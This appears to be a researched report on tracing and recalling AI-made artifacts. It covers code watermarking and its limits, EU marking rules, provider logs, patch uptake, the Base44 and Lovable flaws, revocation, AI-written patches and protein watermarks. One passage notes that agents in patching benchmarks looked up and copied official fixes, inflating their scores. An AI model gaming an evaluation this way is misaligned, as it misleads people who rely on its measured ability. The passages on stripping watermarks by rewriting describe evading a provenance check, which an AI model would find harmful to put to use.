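A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that someone with the key can detect. It is part of the code itself, so unlike a line in a commit message, it can survive when someone copies the code into another project without its history. The company that runs the model adds the watermark as the model writes, so the developer doesn't have to declare anything.

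Watermarks work well on long passages of prose but are much weaker on code, because a model has few free choices when it writes a program. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can also remove the mark completely. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, but not source code.

### Green and red tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The standard watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, slightly changes those scores. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, describe the procedure, which works like this:

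1. The system combines the preceding token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. That number determines which tokens are "green" at this step. They make up a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and the rest are "red".
3. The system adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, so the model chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the key works out the green list for each position and counts the green tokens.

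Unmarked text contains green tokens too, but only about a share γ of them. If g of the T tokens in a text are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. With a threshold of z = 4, the detector wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 32,000.

If γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the watermark raises the green share to 70% in a piece of prose of that length, then g = 140 and z ≈ 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high.

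Now suppose the 200 tokens are code, and only a fifth of them leave the model any choice. Of those 40 tokens, 28 are green. The other 160 would have been the same without the watermark, so about 80 are green by chance. The total is 108, which gives z ≈ 1.1, and about one unmarked text in eight would score at least as high. With 54% green tokens, the detector needs about 2,500 tokens to reach z = 4, whereas it needs only 100 for the prose.

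At ten tokens a line, 2,500 tokens is about 250 lines of unedited code. Many changes are far shorter; the typical fix for a Linux vulnerability is four lines.

Identifying the model is harder than recognising that some AI wrote the code. If 100 models each had their own key, the detector would have to run 100 tests on every file. At a threshold of z = 4, a million unmarked files would then produce about 3,200 false alarms, compared with 32 with a single key.

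### Why code has low entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

Code has many tokens that leave the model little choice. After "for i in range", a Python program almost always needs an opening bracket. The model has more freedom when it names a variable or writes text for the user. Yu and colleagues measured entropy in a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and found that it was higher on average for names and values than for keywords, operators and punctuation.

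A larger bonus δ doesn't solve the problem. With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If the two tokens were equally likely, this raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%, which does no harm if both are equally good. But if the right token is red and has a probability of 99%, the same bonus raises the chance of a wrong green token from 1% to about 7%. An error rate that high over hundreds of tokens would ruin most programs.

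### Marking only the free choices

One remedy is to ignore the predictable tokens. If the detector in the example could count only the tokens where the model had a choice, it would need 100 of them to reach z = 4. About 500 tokens of code would contain that many, compared with the 2,500 tokens needed when every token is counted.

Several methods try to get close to this:

- **SWEET** marks and counts only tokens whose entropy is above a threshold.
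- **EWD** gives high-entropy tokens more weight during detection.
- **Code Acrostic** uses a secret list of cue tokens, after which the next token is usually hard to predict, and marks only the tokens that follow them.
- **Grammar-Driven Watermark** gives a bonus only to tokens that the programming language's grammar allows, and a larger one to names and values than to keywords and punctuation.

SWEET and EWD have to run a language model during detection to estimate the entropy. Code Acrostic avoids this by preparing its list in advance from a large collection of text.

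*CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with three others on 164 short Python problems, using a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. It measures detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last two columns show the share of marked samples the detector flagged, first with the natural-language comments and explanations included, then for the code alone.

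| Method | AUROC | Flagged, with comments | Flagged, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard watermark | 0.685 | 24% | 17% |
| SWEET | 0.692 | 87% | 16% |
| EWD | 0.750 | 87% | 21% |
| Code Acrostic | 0.772 | 85% | 35% |

SWEET and EWD had excellent detection results only when the detector had the natural language around the code. Most of their signal was in that text, which a developer may never copy into the program. On the code alone, Code Acrostic kept more of its signal but still missed about two-thirds of the samples. The model solved 51.2% of the problems with the Code Acrostic watermark and 53.1% without a watermark, a difference of three problems.

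These samples were short, and longer programs would give better results. Scores also depend heavily on the model and the strength of the watermark. Other tests of SWEET have reached an AUROC above 0.9, but they used a larger model and settings that could reduce the number of correct answers by up to a fifth.

Yu and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared in Python, Java and Go, Grammar-Driven Watermark best balanced working code with detection. They found that it kept this lead after seven kinds of changes that preserve a program's behaviour, but all the methods could still have become less reliable.

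### Getting more evidence from each token

In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) studied how much evidence a single token can provide, rather than how to choose better places for the mark. They considered watermarks that leave the model's output unchanged on average, so a user without the key would notice no loss of quality.

In the green-and-red method, each token scores 1 or 0. Tsur and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much any watermark with two-valued scores can raise the average score in the worst case. If the most likely token has probability at most λ, where λ is at least one half, and the vocabulary has m tokens, the limit is m(1 − λ)/(2(m − 1)), which is almost exactly (1 − λ)/2 for a large vocabulary.

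The table turns the limit into text lengths, using the z formula with γ = 0.5 and assuming that every token is equally predictable.

| Probability of the most likely token | Highest possible gain per token | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 64 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 160,000 |

Real code mixes predictable tokens with ones the model can choose more freely, so it falls between these cases. But the table shows why better engineering can't make a watermark reliable in a short piece of very predictable code.

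SimplexWater reaches the limit exactly. Tsur and colleagues found that designing the best two-valued watermark is equivalent to finding a set of binary strings that differ from each other in as many places as possible. This is an old problem in coding theory, so they could use a known solution.

HeavyWater exceeds the limit by allowing scores other than 0 and 1. It draws the scores at random from a distribution in which a few are very large. When the model has a choice of tokens, the watermark favours those with higher scores, so an occasional very large score adds a lot of evidence that the watermark is present.

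In a coding test with the model Llama2-7B, the two methods improved detection strength by up to 250% over the standard method. Tsur and colleagues measured strength as −log₁₀ p, where p is the chance that unmarked text would score as high. A 250% gain could turn a p of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million. This is a large improvement for unedited code, but the detector must still reconstruct the random numbers that the watermark used, usually from the preceding tokens, and editing can change those tokens.

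### A proof for low-entropy text

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, proved that under certain conditions a watermark in low-entropy text can be impossible to notice and still survive changes.

Some watermarking schemes are designed to be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell marked output from ordinary output without the key. This is stricter than preserving quality on average, because the outputs must remain indistinguishable even if someone collects and compares many of them.

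Their method uses a pseudorandom code, which produces strings that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can still recognise after many symbols have changed. As the text is generated, the watermark matches the model's choices to such a string wherever it can do so without altering the probabilities. Predictable tokens often fail to match, but the code tolerates these errors.

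Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens whose entropy grows with vocabulary size. A uniformly random choice among 100,000 tokens has about 16.6 bits of entropy, and code rarely comes near that. The scheme by Mazor and colleagues needs only about one bit per token in a constant fraction of the tokens, however large the vocabulary. Their watermark survives random replacement of any share of the tokens below one half, provided that learning parity with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is as hard as most experts believe.

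In the proof, the tokens that change are picked at random, though an attacker can decide in advance what might replace each one. But someone who rewrites a program makes systematic changes, such as renaming a variable everywhere it appears. For changes that an attacker chooses freely, Mazor and colleagues offer a guarantee only when a very small share of the tokens change, and under a different assumption.

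They also explain why no scheme can do much better at this level of entropy. Suppose a model writes a long series of tokens, each equally likely to be "Zero" or "One". By changing up to half of the tokens, an attacker can turn the output into any of at least half of all possible series. If the mark survived every such change, the detector would have to flag at least half of all series, so it would flag random text at least half the time.

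The result therefore removes one theoretical objection to watermarking code, but it doesn't provide a practical tool. The guarantee applies only to outputs above a minimum length, which may be much greater than the length of a typical function.

### Rewriting, editing and compiling

*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a watermark when someone rewrites a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. Its theorem covers every watermark that chooses its green tokens, or the equivalent, based on the few tokens before them. That includes SWEET, the standard method and SynthID, which Google developed and already uses.

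According to the theorem, as marked programs are rewritten more, the rate at which the detector flags them approaches its false-alarm rate, until it can't distinguish them from unmarked programs. For example, a detector that flags 1% of unmarked programs would flag about 1% of sufficiently rewritten marked ones and miss the other 99%.

Every program belongs to a family of equivalent programs that the rewriting could turn it into. The proof needs one assumption, which Zhang and colleagues call distribution consistency, that the detector's scores are spread the same way within each family as across code in general. This is plausible because the watermark depends on the exact wording of the code, while the family depends mostly on what the code does.

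Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,620 marked Python programs, and the scores were consistent with it in 96.11% of cases. The remaining 3.89% are no reason to doubt it, because the test would reject about 5% of cases by chance even if the assumption always held. However, the test used only 30 rewritten versions of each program, so it could have missed small deviations.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues tested three watermarks with two models, in Python and JavaScript. On one of the models, Llama 3.1, each watermark had settings that achieved an AUROC above 0.9 before rewriting and kept at least 80% of the unmarked model's success rate. After rewriting, AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6 in all but 9 of 1,280 results, and none of those nine kept 80% of the success rate. Using shorter or longer runs of preceding tokens made no difference.

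Yu and colleagues' newer method also uses the preceding token to choose its green tokens, so the theorem should apply to it. Watermarks based on what a program does, rather than how it is written, might survive. Zhang and colleagues sketch such a design but have not tested it.

Routine formatting and editing can also remove a watermark. An automatic formatter changes spacing and line breaks, and developers rename variables and reorganise functions. Each changed token also affects later positions, because the green list at each position depends on the tokens before it. If the list depends on the four preceding tokens and 10% of tokens change at random, only about 59% of positions keep their original list and token. In the prose example, this would lower z from 5.7 to about 3.3, below the threshold, while the code example had almost no signal even before such changes.

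Compiling removes these marks entirely because it turns the source code into machine instructions, which don't preserve the sequence of tokens. An investigator who has only the compiled program therefore can't test it for a watermark.

Some methods put the mark in the names instead. *PromptMark* (2026) describes a watermark that users can add by instructing the model, without access to its inner workings. The detector checks the first characters of names and comments. This could help a company that buys access to someone else's model, but ordinary renaming would damage the mark.

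Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the standard watermark. The software that selects each token adds that watermark, and whoever runs the model controls the software.

### The exemption in EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, according to the *EU AI Act Update* from the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

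Code is written as text, so it was unclear at first whether the duty covered it. In December, the first draft of the European Commission's Code of Practice (2025) listed marking AI-generated code as an open question. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, excluded source code from the duty.

The exemption covers scripts, database queries, configuration files, software libraries, and natural-language comments that are an integral part of the code (European Commission, 2026). The Commission reasons that Article 50 is meant to protect people from deception and manipulation, so it does not target content that people aren't meant to read or act on. Engineering designs and other strictly technical outputs can also be exempt, but only if they stay within the organisation, reach a limited group of professionals,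 and have safeguards against misuse.

The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them. A provider can still choose to watermark code.

In June, the European Commission (2026) published the final Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet the duty for other content. It requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text", which Freshfields (*EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026) interprets as text under 200 tokens. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

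A chatbot that explains its code at length may therefore be legally required to mark the explanation but not the program, which is the part developers keep. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with SWEET and EWD. Those methods are meant to mark the code too, but their marks were much easier to detect when the prose was included.

The exemption probably makes flaws only slightly harder to trace. A duty to mark code would have covered long, unedited files from companies that comply, and for most of those files, the project's history could hold a more informative record. Article 50 is also meant to show whether AI made the content, not to trace flaws, and naming the model is optional under the Code of Practice.

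The rules for open models leave another gap, even for ordinary text. Providers of complete open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but the European Commission does not apply it to models released on their own. The Commission only encourages their developers to build in marking.

### Watermarks and provider logs

A watermark can still identify AI-generated code when people cooperate and don't edit the output. For example, an AI company could use one to keep its own models' code out of future training data. If a project's history has been lost, a company could also use a watermark to find long files that came straight from its coding agent. A strong watermark in such a file is good evidence of where it came from, but a missing one is evidence of very little, because the code could be human-written, edited, too short or from a model without a watermark.

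Alternatively, the provider can keep a log of what its models write. Someone who finds suspicious code can then ask the provider to search the log for it.

| | Watermark | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Short code | Usually too little evidence | Works if the code is distinctive |
| Edited code | Signal weakens with each change | Can match the parts that remain |
| Compiled program | No tokens left to test | Needs the original source code |
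| Model and date | Needs a separate key for each model, and gives no date | Can record both |
| Who can check | Anyone with the detector | Only the provider, or someone it allows to search |
| Privacy | No need to store outputs | Stores customers' code |

A log is much more useful than a watermark for tracing flaws. If a provider learns that one of its models keeps making the same mistake in access checks, it can search its log for that pattern and warn the customers who received the flawed code. With a watermark, someone would first have to obtain each customer's code and test it, and much of that code is private.

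Many programmers write the same simple loop, so matching a few common lines to a log of AI output doesn't prove that an AI wrote them. A log also can't include code from an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own machine.

Privacy may be the largest obstacle to logging, because the code that companies write with AI is often confidential. In the Code of Practice, the European Commission treats logging as an optional addition to watermarks and notes that it may suit text. But signatories who use it must log only outputs, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. These conditions apply to content covered by the marking duty, but customers are likely to want similar protection for their code.

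A log would be much less useful for finding old flaws if the provider deleted its records after a few months, because vulnerabilities often last for years and most would be discovered after the records were gone. The provider could instead keep only hashes of short stretches of code, which would let it recognise exact copies without storing readable text. But it couldn't search the hashes for a newly discovered type of mistake, because a hash doesn't show what the code does.

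## How fast and how fully do fixes and withdrawals reach deployed copies?

Uptake, the share of copies in use that have a fix, depends mostly on who has to install it. A company that runs an app on its own servers can fix it for every customer within a day. When customers have to install the fix themselves, many take weeks, and some copies never get it.

A maker can also try to withdraw the artifact by revoking it, which means making deployed copies stop working, or stop being trusted, without their users' help. Most revocation methods don't reach copies that have lost contact with the maker. AI agents can write patches quickly, but there is little evidence so far that users get working fixes sooner.

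### From hosted services to copied code

| Artifact | Who installs the fix | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as an app on the maker's own servers | The maker, once for everybody | Writing and testing the fix |
| Automatically updated program, such as a browser | Each device, when the maker sends the update | Devices that are switched off, offline or waiting for a restart |
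| Package that others build into their products | The maker of each product, then that product's users | Every maker in the chain has to release a new version |
| Copied code with no link back | Whoever has the copy, if they hear of the flaw | Nobody knows where the copies are |

For packages, the delays add up. Suppose an attacker could reach the flaw in text-parser through the hospital's billing program. After text-parser's maintainer releases a fix, the maintainers of pdf-writer have to adopt it, the billing company has to build a new release, and the hospital has to install that release. If each step takes two weeks, the hospital stays exposed for six weeks after the fix comes out.

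Code that an AI agent writes into a project usually belongs in the last row. A developer who installs a public package can receive its maintainer's fixes, but the same function written from scratch by an agent has no maintainer outside the project, even if the model has written almost identical code for thousands of other people.

### Base44 and Lovable

AI app builders let people create a web app by describing what it should do. Two of them, Base44 and Lovable, had serious access flaws in 2025, and the repairs were very different.

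In July 2025 the security company Wiz found that outsiders could get into private apps built with Base44. Base44 had left two functions open to everyone, one that registered a new user and one that confirmed the user's email address. Both needed only the app's ID, which was visible in the app's web address. An attacker could create a working account on an app restricted to invited staff.

Wiz reported the flaw on July 9 and confirmed on July 10 that the fix worked. All Base44 apps shared the same login system, so one repair covered them all and customers didn't have to do anything. Base44's owner, Wix (not Wiz), found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

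*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Lovable apps can expose their data. A Lovable app typically sends requests from the visitor's browser straight to a database that the app's owner has set up with another company, Supabase. The key for these requests is public by design. The database protects its data with row-level security, rules that set which rows each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing or wrong, a visitor can turn a request for one record into a request for the whole table.

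On March 21, 2025, Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase and found 303 badly protected access points in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed more. Palmer worked for Replit, a rival of Lovable, but an engineer at another company independently found the same weakness in April and publicly demonstrated it.

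Lovable couldn't repair these apps with a single change, because the right rules depend on what each app is for. A shop, for example, should make its product list public but not its customer list. Lovable added a security scanner in April, but Palmer says it checked only whether an app had any rules, not whether they were correct. On May 24 Palmer could still insert a record marked "paid" into an app maintained by a Lovable employee, without paying. Lovable disputes the official vulnerability record, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Palmer gives no later count of how many of the 170 owners fixed their apps.

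Central control of a hosted service makes a fast repair possible but doesn't guarantee one, and the maker can just as easily undo a fix for everyone. In 2026 a flaw in Lovable's own platform let anyone with a free account read data from other people's projects. A researcher reported it on March 3, but projects created before November 2025 were still exposed when the flaw became public 48 days later, according to BeyondMachines' *Lovable AI Platform Exposed Thousands of Projects via BOLA Vulnerability*. VPNCentral reports that Lovable said it had already blocked access to the chats in public projects, but a permissions change in February accidentally restored it.

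A platform also needs to know which apps are broken. In May 2026 the company RedAccess reported that apps built on several platforms were exposing data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) quotes Base44's reply that the owners of two of these apps had deliberately made them public. Base44 and Lovable complained that RedAccess had not given them the web addresses they needed to check its findings.

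### How long companies take to patch

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* has some of the largest-scale figures on patching for ordinary software. In the 2026 edition, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities, down from 38%. They had partly fixed another 58% and left 16% unfixed (Blizine, 2026).

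These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and include only flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Verizon's partner Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, contributed more than a billion anonymised repair records from four years (Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Organisations that scan their machines are probably better than average at patching, and flaws on CISA's list are supposed to get priority. Uptake of fixes for ordinary flaws in small companies is therefore likely to be lower.

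"Partly fixed" presumably means an organisation had patched some of its machines and not others, so the 26% is not the share of copies with a fix. Abbasi comes closer to measuring that share, reporting that 35% of vulnerable copies were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. About 9% had little prospect of a fix.

Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The nine days probably count each machine separately, while the 43 days run until an organisation has patched its last machine, so both figures can be right. Suppose a company has 20 affected machines, and each unpatched machine has a 50% chance of being patched in any nine-day period. After 44 days, a given machine has about a 97% chance of having been patched, but the chance that all 20 have been patched is only about 50%. The 43-day figure matters more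 for security because an attacker may need just one unpatched machine.

Companies closed more vulnerable copies in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number linked to CISA's list had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11 (CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*). Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but judging by these numbers, uptake seems likely to fall further if AI models find flaws faster than people can install fixes.

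### Attacks before the patch

Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first known attack on a flaw came, on average, seven days before the release of its patch. This average, called the mean time-to-exploit, was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A negative mean shows that attackers exploit some flaws well before a patch exists, but not that they exploit most flaws that early. If attackers exploited two of ten flaws 75 days before the patch and the other eight 10 days after it, the mean would be (−150 + 80)/10 = −7 days, even though prompt patching would have preceded the first attack on eight of the ten. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited.

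The date of the first attack also doesn't show when most victims were hit. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more did so afterwards. Users who patched quickly could still avoid attacks by the later groups. For the same reason, adding Mandiant's seven days to Verizon's 43 doesn't show that a typical company is under attack for 50 days.

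Even installing the fix immediately, however, would have been too late for the earliest victims. Attackers can also compare a patched program with the old version to find the flaw, and AI may shorten the time they need to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run.

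### Withdrawing packages, certificates and apps

When a registry deletes a package version, new installs from that registry fail, but installed copies keep running. Many companies keep a cache or mirror of the registry, which may keep serving the deleted version. Installs that use a lockfile naming the version will still request it. Guo and colleagues recovered thousands of deleted malicious versions from other servers, which shows how long such copies can remain available.

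Deletion can also break software that depends on the package. In 2016 a developer removed left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package, from npm, and thousands of projects failed to build until npm restored it. Rust's package registry lets developers yank a version instead of deleting it. New projects can't select a yanked version, but projects whose lockfiles already name it can still install it. This avoids breaking those projects but leaves the flawed version in them.

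Another method is to revoke the certificate behind a program's signature. A maker signs a program with a private key, and a certificate from a trusted issuer confirms whose key it is. If someone steals the key, the issuer can add the certificate to a public list of revoked ones. This protects only devices that check the list. Many don't check, or accept the certificate if the issuer doesn't answer, so an attacker can keep a revoked certificate working by blocking the connection to the issuer.

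Stricter checks can also disrupt ordinary use. In November 2020 many Mac users had trouble opening apps because an Apple server that answered certificate checks had become slow. Revoking a certificate to stop one flawed program can block harmless ones too, since the maker may have signed hundreds of them with the same key. The issuer can set the revocation date so that programs with an earlier trusted timestamp remain valid, but so does any flawed program timestamped before that date.

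App stores and browser makers have more direct control. Google can remove a harmful app from Android phones and disable a malicious extension in Chrome without asking the user. But the command has to reach the device, and removing a program doesn't undo what it has already done. When Google remotely removed a family of malicious apps called DroidDream in 2011, it also had to send phones a program to reverse the malware's changes to the system. It could not recover data the attackers had already taken. An extension with an accidental flaw may stay installed after the store stops offering it.

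### Copies that expire

Revocation fails if the message doesn't arrive. Expiry works the other way round: a copy stops unless somebody renews it.

Browsers already reject a website's certificate after the expiry date written in it, without having to ask the issuer. Since March 2026 a new public web certificate can last at most 200 days, down from 398, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days. If a thief steals a site's key one day after the certificate was issued, and browsers ignore the revocation, the thief can impersonate the site for another 199 days with a 200-day certificate but only about five days with a six-day one.

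A maker could apply the same idea to a program. Each copy would need a signed permit that lasts seven days, and would request a new one every day. To withdraw the program, the maker would refuse these requests, and connected copies would stop within a day. A copy that could not reach the maker would stop when its last permit expired, at most seven days after the withdrawal. Longer permits would keep copies running through longer outages of the maker's servers, but would also let disconnected copies of a withdrawn program run longer.

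Expiry works only if users leave the check in place. Anyone with the source code can delete the check, so expiry does little for open-source packages or for code copied into another project.

Missed certificate renewals have caused large outages. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the UK's O2 network. In May 2019, Mozilla let a certificate for signing Firefox add-ons expire, and Firefox disabled almost all users' add-ons, including ones that protected privacy. Neither product had a new flaw that justified the shutdown.

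Expiring permits also give power to whoever renews them. A maker could stop a customer's copy during a payment dispute, a government could order the maker to stop copies in another country, and a bankrupt maker might leave every customer without a working program. After sanctions kept some Russian websites from renewing their certificates in 2022, Russia set up its own certificate issuer. Suddenly stopping a hospital's billing program could do more harm than many flaws would. Short-lived permits make more sense for an AI-built tool that people can do without for a day.

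### Do AI agents speed up fixing?

In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories for signs of AI agents. They found signs in 469 advisories, after discarding 29 where the only evidence was a human contributor named Devin. The share of advisories with signs of AI rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026.

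Advisories with signs of AI did not get through GitHub's review any faster. They took a mean of 21.95 days from publication to review, compared with 19.45 days for other advisories from the same months, a difference small enough to be chance. When Segal and colleagues matched advisories by week, those with signs of AI were modestly slower on the more common of two routes to review.

The study measures how long GitHub took to review an advisory, so an agent might have cut the time to write the patch from a week to an hour without affecting the result. The review still matters for uptake because reviewed advisories trigger Dependabot's alerts to users.

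Waiting for review has become a serious delay. The median wait for advisories that started in a project's own repository rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. GitHub reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number, and blamed the longer waits on the surge in submissions. Segal and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have contributed by making changes easier to submit, although they can't establish the cause from public timestamps.

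Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows a similar bottleneck. By May 22, 2026, it had reported 1,596 findings to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, according to The Decoder. By November 2, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic (2026)). The number without a known patch had risen from about 1,500 to about 4,460. More than two-thirds of the disclosures came after May 22, so maintainers had little time to fix many of them. They may also have fixed some without telling Anthropic.

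Anthropic attributes the delay to the limited number of people who can assess the reports, design patches and deploy them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Better patch-writing agents would reduce only part of the delay, because a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each patch, and users still have to install it.

### Faulty fixes

A bad patch can leave the flaw open or break something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested AI-written patches for 112 real bugs in 84 projects. The researchers checked whether the program still built, whether the known attack still worked, and whether the project's existing tests still passed. Then they ran the tests that the project's developers had added with the original fix.

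One bug was in range(), a PHP function that makes a list of values between two limits. Calling it with the number 9.9 and an empty list crashed PHP. The developers corrected the faulty check that had let the empty list through as text. A more defensive patch rejects any pair of inputs unless both are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but the defensive patch also gives an error for 9.9 with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test catches this mistake.

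The AI-written patches often stopped the known attack, but they passed the developers' tests much less often, and newer models did only slightly better. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the results probably understate what current agents can do. But some errors in such tests inflate agents' scores. In several cases, an agent with internet access looked up the bug and copied the official fix.

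Other tests found many incomplete patches. Of 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed on both security and normal function (Al-Maamari, *Why LLMs Fail*, 2026). Success rates ranged from 45% for infinite loops to zero for missing input checks. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws in software built around a language model. Agents' failed repairs of these flaws most often kept the program working but left part of the attack path open. Some blocked only particular keywords or one route for a malicious message.

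Fixes can also add flaws. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 programming tasks in which Llama 3.3, now an old model, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Makers therefore have good reason to release AI-written fixes in stages, even if that slows uptake a little.

Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the known attack but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong when attackers are already using that attack, since blocking it at least delays them. False assurance is still a problem, though, because a scanner that checks only version numbers will report the flaw as fixed on every machine with the new version, and uptake figures based on such scans will count those machines as safe.

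## Can AI-made designs for proteins, organisms, chips and machines be traced or recalled?

Developers can patch a flawed program over the internet, but once a design becomes a physical thing, such as a protein in a freezer or a bracket in a machine, somebody usually has to find the copies and repair, replace or destroy them one by one. Organisms are even harder to recall because they reproduce.

Watermarks can link some AI-designed proteins and DNA to the model or person that produced them, at least when people cooperate. Recalling them is much harder. Recall works best when copies have to pass a checkpoint, such as a company that makes DNA to order, or when the maker built in a control before release.

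### Marks in protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Some AI models produce the shape, as a list of atom positions, and others produce the sequence of amino acids. The two outputs need different watermarks.

*FoldMark* (2024) describes a way to mark protein shapes with a user's number. A trained encoder shifts the atoms slightly to encode the number in bits, and a trained decoder reads it back. The protein model then gets a small set of extra weights so that it produces marked shapes itself. A later version of the work reported recovering more than 95% of the bits in a 32-bit number.

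A decoder that tolerates a few wrong bits is more likely to match the wrong user as the number of users grows. Suppose it accepts a user's number if at most two of the 32 bits are wrong. A random wrong number would then pass about once in 8 million tries. A false match is very unlikely with 1,000 users, but with a million there is a 12% chance that somebody else's number also fits. The decoder would still miss about a fifth of genuine marks if each bit had a 5% chance of being wrong.

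Longer numbers help. *MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 64 bits and added the shifts while the model was generating the protein's shape, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In tests on six protein models, the method recovered more than 95% of the bits and detected every marked shape. It still detected over 99% of them after rotation, added noise or the removal of 30% of the chain.

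The detector requires only 44 of the 64 bits to match. An unmarked shape would meet that threshold by chance about once in 540 tries, so comparing one with 1,000 users' numbers would produce about two false matches. Requiring 56 matching bits would cut the chance of a false match to less than one in a billion per user and still accept nearly all genuine marks.

These marks may not carry over from the computer file to the physical protein. A laboratory makes a protein from its sequence, which another program derives from the shape. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that their marks had very little effect on that sequence. This is good for the protein's function, but an investigator with only a vial of the protein would probably find little of the mark.

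### Marks in protein sequences

A watermark in the sequence can survive manufacture. As with text, a secret key influences which amino acid the model picks at each position.

*Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which an authority gives each researcher a private key. A DNA supplier can check a customer's watermark on its own computer, without sending the confidential sequence to anyone. If the watermark is too weak, the researcher can still submit the sequence to the authority for approval.

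One study simulated 1,000 researchers who each designed ten proteins of 300 amino acids. The detector missed 0.22% of the marks when given the right key, and accepted a wrong key in about 0.01% of cases. That is accurate enough for a supplier that checks one customer's key. But an investigator with an unknown protein would have to try all 1,000 keys, and would get a false match for about one protein in ten. Tracing an unknown protein therefore needs a stricter threshold than checking a single key, and would miss more genuine marks.

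The mark can survive many mutations. Replacing every alanine in a sequence with glycine, another amino acid, lowered the average score but left the mark detectable. Each position's mark depends on the five amino acids chosen before it, so if 5% of the amino acids change at random, about 74% of positions keep their signal. As with code, the mark is weak where the model has few choices.

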